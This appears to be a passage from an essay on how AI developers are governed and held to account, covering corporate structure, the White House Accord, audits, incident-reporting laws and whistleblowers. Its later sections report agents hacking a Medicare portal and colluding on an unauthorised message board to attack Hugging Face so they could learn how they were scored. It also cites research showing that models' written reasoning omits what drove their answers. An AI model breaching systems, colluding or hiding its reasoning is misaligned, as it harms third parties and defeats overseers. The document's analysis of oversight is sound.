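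Even if a shareholder won the full $300 million, the money would go to the developer and the hospital would get nothing. And if nobody had traced the attack to the developer, the developer would have lost no money for a shareholder to recover. Shareholders of the nurse's bank likewise have no loss to recover as long as its wrong refusals stay profitable. Delaware law forbids directors to knowingly break the law, even when the company profits, but it doesn't let the nurse enforce that rule.

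So far, shareholders have mostly sued over what companies said about AI. Cornerstone Research counted 15 such securities class actions in the United States in 2024, up from seven in 2023. Investors in Upstart, whose model scores loan applicants, accused it of exaggerating how well the model adapted to changes in the economy, and a federal judge let part of the case continue. Such suits compensate investors who paid too much for their shares, but not applicants whom the model refused by mistake.

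### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a wider purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company materially affects. Anthropic's purpose, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

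Directors have a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance. A Delaware court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement would have made. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must weigh. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

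So this status helps protect directors from shareholders who object to delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, but it does much less to make directors delay one. The hospital could sue the developer for damage to its records, but it couldn't sue the directors for giving too little weight to hospitals' interests.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The corporation technically remains under the nonprofit's control, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about a quarter of the shares. Its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

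A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to protect them. Both negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's reorganisation go ahead. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation keeps a safety committee that can halt a model's release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

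These conditions are stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. However, when OpenAI's reorganisation took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could remove board members for ignoring a warning were mostly board members themselves. The attorneys general are independent of OpenAI, but they rely on it for much of their information and have many other cases.

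Other people have struggled to enforce OpenAI's mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that he plans to appeal.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

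OpenAI's board has dismissed a chief executive once. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

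By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. At that valuation, a 0.001 per cent stake was worth $860,000. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

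Nobody showed that OpenAI's directors lacked the legal power to remove Sam Altman. Some people conclude from his return that a nonprofit can't control a company whose value lies in its staff, since the staff can leave. Others blame the way the board handled the removal. The directors gave one vague reason, had no lasting replacement ready and did not prepare employees or investors. In 2024, months after Altman's return, Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, explained that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

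Better preparation would probably have helped. Employees might have hesitated to sign if the board had shown them evidence and introduced a successor they respected. But Microsoft could still have made the same offer, and a delayed share sale would have cost the employees just as much. A board that wants to be able to dismiss a chief executive over safety needs to know in advance who would immediately take over and how the company would pay its bills.

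### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders can direct that vote, since the group decides by majority. They could therefore elect a director even if every public shareholder voted against the candidate.

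NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It can only remove the directors it elected and choose others who might dismiss him. Those directors would then face the same problem as OpenAI's directors, and Amodei might have six other founders on his side.

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees chose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trustees control the board only as long as the founders and employees accept it.

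The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Listed companies normally need independent directors on the committee that nominates board members. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister, so she would have a say in nominating the people who supervise them both.

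### Founder-controlled companies

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Each can replace the directors who might dismiss him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's arrangement in the same tradition, although it spreads the founders' votes among seven people and gives a trust a majority of the board seats.

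| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects and removes directors? | The foundation | The trust for four seats, mainly the founders for three | The founder or chief executive with most of the votes |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The board | The board, but he can replace its members |
| Who can sue over a wider purpose? | Shareholders with a large enough stake, and the attorneys general over charitable assets | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Nobody, because neither company is legally bound to one in this way |

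Founders with this much control can put safety ahead of profit without fearing a shareholder revolt, but they can also ignore shareholders who worry about safety. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg could outvote them every time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

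Shareholders can still go to court. Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors for failing to protect users' privacy, and the case settled for $190 million after a trial began in 2025. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for bringing a derivative suit. At SpaceX's offer price, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, a 3 per cent stake would be worth about $53 billion.

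### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing but said it had not decided when to go ahead.

A listing makes it far easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and purpose. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a shareholder would have needed a 2 per cent stake, worth about $19.3 billion, to sue. Now $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A safety campaigner with wealthy backers could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety, and the directors would have the same wide discretion in either case.

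Listed companies must also publish audited accounts and disclose their main risks, and investors can sue if these statements are misleading. Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Axios suggested in June that this might make the shares less attractive. The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, which shows strong demand but not whether investors would have paid more for an Anthropic without such a purpose.

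The founders' votes do not free Anthropic from its obligations to suppliers. The Tech Portal reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it could probably afford to delay a model for several months. A delay of several years would be much harder, because the other $826 billion, due later, would have to come largely from new sales or investors.

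### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

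Nobody outside Anthropic could have held the company to its original promise. The policy let the board amend its terms in consultation with the trust, so the company could withdraw the promise without breaking it.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the most advanced models may end up in worse hands. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus also treats pacing AI development as something the whole industry has to do together. But a developer is least likely to have a significant lead when the race is close, which is also when it has the most reason to cut corners. The new condition therefore removes the promise when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

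On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He set no test for when the systems would be safe enough and named nobody outside the company to judge it. Investors could sue if he knew the statement was false and they lost money when the truth came out, but they would have no loss to claim if the company released a model too early and its shares rose.

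A company that wanted to bind itself more firmly could put the commitment in its charter and require the trust's consent for any change to it. It could also sign a contract that an outsider could enforce. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it lets them rewrite a framework as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of controls, set out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed the dates below, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

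| Layer | What the company promised | Date | Closest equivalent in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Checks on payments and bookkeeping |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix faults | 31 December 2026 | Internal audit |
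| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Outside accounting firm |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Audit committee |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards must be in place, so the auditors may start without settled criteria. The signatories will also write the standards. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

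The Accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dismissed it, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, saw it more favourably, as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

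The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since the law usually bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The board committee may also affect directors' legal liability, which the Accord doesn't mention. When the committee receives an auditor's warning, it creates a record that the directors knew about the danger, which a shareholder would need for an oversight claim. But having the committee also gives the directors a defence against the accusation that they had no reporting system. They would be most exposed if they let the reports pile up instead of reading them and acting on them.

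### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken voluntary promises. Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls when the auditor has not finished. The FTC could call that deceptive if the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect what they bought. A developer whose board committee met two months after its target date would face much less risk of FTC action, because it had promised only to aim for that date and few customers would have relied on it.

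For a first deception, the FTC usually seeks an order requiring the company to stop, and can fine it for breaking that order. The process is slow, but an order could make a voluntary promise binding for many years.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that deceive consumers about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks consumer protection liability also extends to what a company's agents do. That would allow a case about unfair harm even if the company had promised nothing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

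Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group coordinating federal AI policy, so he may have to investigate companies whose cooperation his colleagues there are seeking. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) examines AI governance after the court case that followed. An agency that answers closely to the president is unlikely to be stricter than he wants in enforcing an accord he signed.

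### What financial controls have that the Accord lacks

The four layers closely resemble how listed companies check their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes executives certify their company's accounts, and Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess the company's financial controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also assess those controls.

Say a company requires a second manager to approve any payment above $10,000. The auditor picks 25 such payments and looks for the second signature on each. If so many are missing that the accounts could contain a large error, the company must publicly disclose a "material weakness", and its share price may fall. The auditor follows published standards, and a separate body inspects the auditor. Under the Accord, a developer could receive an equally bad report and keep it inside the company.

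The tests are also less informative for an AI developer. A control that lets an agent escape once in 1,000 runs has about a 98 per cent chance of passing 25 tests in a row. If the developer runs 100,000 agents a day, about 100 will escape daily. A company can survive a few unsigned payments, since its accounts only have to be accurate enough for investors, but a single escaped agent could damage a hospital. Payment rules also stay effective for years, whereas a more capable model may get round a control that stopped the last one, so developers would need to test far more often than once a year, and again before each major release.

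Even in finance, these checks miss many weaknesses. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Sarah Rice and David Weber, 2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time, although the law required them to and most had outside auditors. Companies that write their own standards under a voluntary accord have less reason to disclose weaknesses.

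## Outside audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer that finds a serious fault in its own safety controls has little reason to tell anyone, and courts and regulators can't ask about a fault they never hear of. Outsiders can learn what the developer knows if an auditor inspects it, if the law requires it to report its own failures, or if an employee tells them.

### When a company pays its own auditor

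The value of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what she may inspect, and what standard she applies. It also depends on who sees her report and what happens if she finds problems.

Suppose the nurse's bank pays a firm £100,000 a year to audit its scoring system, and the auditor finds that the system wrongly refuses agency workers. If the auditor reports this, the bank may hire another firm, costing hers five more years of fees, or £500,000. If she leaves it out, her firm has a one in ten chance of a £1 million fine, an expected loss of £100,000. She could leave it out without lying, because she might have to judge whether the sample of agency workers was large enough to count, and the fees give her a reason to decide that it wasn't.

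Bond ratings offer evidence that who pays for a rating can affect it. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's during those years. After Standard & Poor's started charging the companies too, its ratings rose to match.

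### The Gujarat pollution audits

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report a two-year experiment in which they and the state's pollution regulator changed this arrangement.

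Researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups and kept the old system for one. In the other group, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then back-checked a random sample of the auditors' measurements by repeating them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

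Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

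The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also relied on a regulator with the power to close a factory.

Inspecting more often achieved much less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen Gujarat factories, and compliance rose only slightly. They think the extra inspections had little effect because the regulator was already good at finding the worst offenders.

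### Reforms to financial auditing

American accounting has never adopted random assignment or central payment of auditors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by disagreeing with its client. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron collapsed, listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor instead of managers. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

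Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of those inspections in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Some countries let the American board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls. The countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it is consistent with the results of the Gujarat back-checks.

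### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a legal limit, and a second person could check their readings at the same chimney. AI auditors have no agreed limit on how often an agent may try to escape its test environment, and two honest auditors can get different results. If an agent tries to escape in 5 per cent of trials, an auditor who runs 40 trials has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. If a back-check then found two or three attempts, that would not show that the first auditor had lied. Different prompts or a newer version of the model could also explain the difference.

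Back-checks could still work if auditors recorded the exact version and prompts they used and ran many more trials. In 1,000 trials, the same agent would escape about 50 times, so an auditor who reported no escapes would have to explain why.

Auditors can also check many things without an agreed standard of safety, including whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, whether its logs are complete, and whether the figures it gave its board match the raw results. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would make them more willing to report what they find, whichever standard they apply.

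Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified people than with hundreds of factories. An evaluator who moved between rival developers would learn each one's secrets, so developers would demand strict confidentiality. Paying evaluators centrally would not raise these problems.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the most advanced AI. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It largely follows laws in California and New York, but neither of those requires outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The House passed the bill 110 to 0 without amending the Senate's version, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

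The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire the same one again.

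The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security or confidentiality, the developer can require her to read this material on its premises and restrict her notes.

The auditor applies a weaker standard, which is whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The Act mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. If that framework commits the developer to stop testing any agent that escapes in more than 1 per cent of trials, the developer can raise the figure to 10 per cent as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor will then judge the developer against the 10 per cent limit.

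The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects security. The Act does not entitle the two offices to the unredacted report, so the officials who would have to act on a bad report may not see all of it.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

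The Act already makes the largest developers share the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could use a similar charge to pay auditors and let the agency assign them, which would bring Illinois much closer to Gujarat's system.

A developer may instead comply by following federal rules that Illinois has approved as equivalent, but those rules must also require independent audits. The audits promised in the White House Accord do not seem to qualify, because the Accord is voluntary.

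### California approves auditors but requires no audit

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. These organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and conflicts of interest, but not on what they found at each company. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the enacted law does not.

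The second law creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors may not check their own work or audit a part of a company where they held a responsible job in the past year. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

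AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to state what she was unable to examine, which would help outsiders judge her conclusions. But she gives her report to the company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Another dispute was over whether an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits. The 2025 version of SB 813, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have had private bodies certify that developers exercised "heightened care", and its supporters wanted certification to serve as a defence against injury claims. The enacted law gives no such immunity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

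An audit may still help a developer that is sued. If a hospital sues because an agent deleted its records, the developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tested whether the agent would break out. In a negligence case, the court would probably have considered the audit even without the clause. The clause could matter more under strict liability, where a defendant's care is normally irrelevant.

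### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a developer can notice a problem during training, whereas an annual auditor might arrive months after the model's release. However, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can change the terms or end the arrangement.

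| | Gujarat's experimental rules | Illinois | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Embedded-evaluator pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The researchers and regulator, from a central fund | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | No legal rule |
| What can the auditor inspect? | The factory's emissions | Everything reasonably necessary | What the company permits | What the developer permits |
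| What is the standard? | Legal pollution limits | The Act and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | None set by law |
| Who sees the result? | The regulator | The public and state officials, after redactions | The company | Whoever the agreement allows |
| What can follow a bad result? | Penalties, including closure | A fine for breaking the Act or the framework | No penalty for the result itself | No penalty for the result itself |

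American bank regulators have long stationed examiners full-time inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and reported in 2009 that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would run the same risk, and they would lack a regulator's power to give orders. Rotating them between companies and giving them the right to report serious findings to a regulator without the company's permission would reduce both problems.

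### What companies must report

Even a good auditor sees only the material she samples. Incident-reporting laws place the duty to report on the company, which usually learns of an incident first. California's rules have applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
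| New York RAISE Act | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours after reasonably believing that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after reasonably believing that one occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

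A voluntary EU code of practice suggests more precise reporting deadlines for developers, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue, whereas a penalty of 3 per cent of annual revenue is $1.2 billion.

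What counts as an incident probably matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In Illinois, the theft or alteration of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's definition is nearly the same. An agent that breaks into a stranger's website and reads some files may therefore fall outside both definitions.

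Aviation has a separate reporting system for less serious incidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses that developers would not volunteer if each one might lead to a fine.

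### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed.

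| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the fault and take the portal offline | 88 |
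| 19 September | The prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 23 November | The responsible minister releases the correspondence | 157 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company says it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to notify the Australian government by about 15 August, 26 days before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To do that, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs promptly.

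The American laws probably wouldn't have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the government rated the impact as low. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The agent got round the blocks on somebody else's website, which is different from deceiving its developer.

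The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. A reporting law therefore needs to name an office that will read the report and pass it on, and set a deadline for telling the public.

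Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at the October hearing Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company should have told those affected much sooner. It had waited to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

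The committee could question OpenAI in public, but any consequences were up to others. The government was considering whether the access broke Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome that requirement.

### The Hugging Face investigations

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the attack might have gone unreported for as long as the Medicare breach.

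On 26 August OpenAI published its account, and two outside groups, the AI-testing nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, each published a report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

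Outsiders can establish facts like these if agents communicate in writing and the developer keeps and shares the messages. An outside count is more credible than the company's own, and a second group can catch the first one's mistakes. But if both groups work from records the developer selected, a gap in those records will mislead both.

The agents' motives are harder to establish than their numbers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Later models may disclose more, but an investigator still can't treat an agent's written reasoning as a reliable account of why it acted.

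Agents' messages also contain little evidence of what OpenAI's managers did or knew, such as who approved the test environment and whether anybody had warned them about it. An investigator needs internal emails and witnesses to find that out. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena both after a plane crash, but METR and Redwood can't. They also depend on developers for access to future models, even if the developers don't pay them.

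Investigating one attack doesn't reveal others. When METR and Redwood published their reports, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and Australia did not learn of it for another 15 days.

### What employees risk by speaking

An employee may know about a problem that auditors missed and that no law requires the company to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly as a result.

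Legal protection against retaliation often fails in practice. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly examined the first three years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals. Some of the losing claims were presumably weak, but success rates this low are unlikely to encourage employees to speak up.

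Paying whistleblowers seems to encourage them to come forward. In American healthcare, employees can sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties in cases worth more than $1 million. Rewards also attract worthless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

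None of the state AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward, and their fines are too small to fund a good one. If a safety researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and a one in four chance of losing her job for speaking out, she stands to lose $750,000 on average. A reward of 30 per cent of a $1 million fine would pay her only $300,000. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

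The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protection for AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code, and Illinois copied much of it. Both laws protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who sees the same test results as these employees falls outside this definition, though the Illinois law also extends the state's general whistleblower statute to reports that a developer has broken the new rules. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on general labour law.

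The largest developers in California and Illinois must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report. At least every quarter, it must tell its officers and directors about the reports, except anyone accused in a report. Directors who have been told would find it hard to claim they weren't warned. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Those companies may simply have been better run, but the finding suggests that a large number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign.

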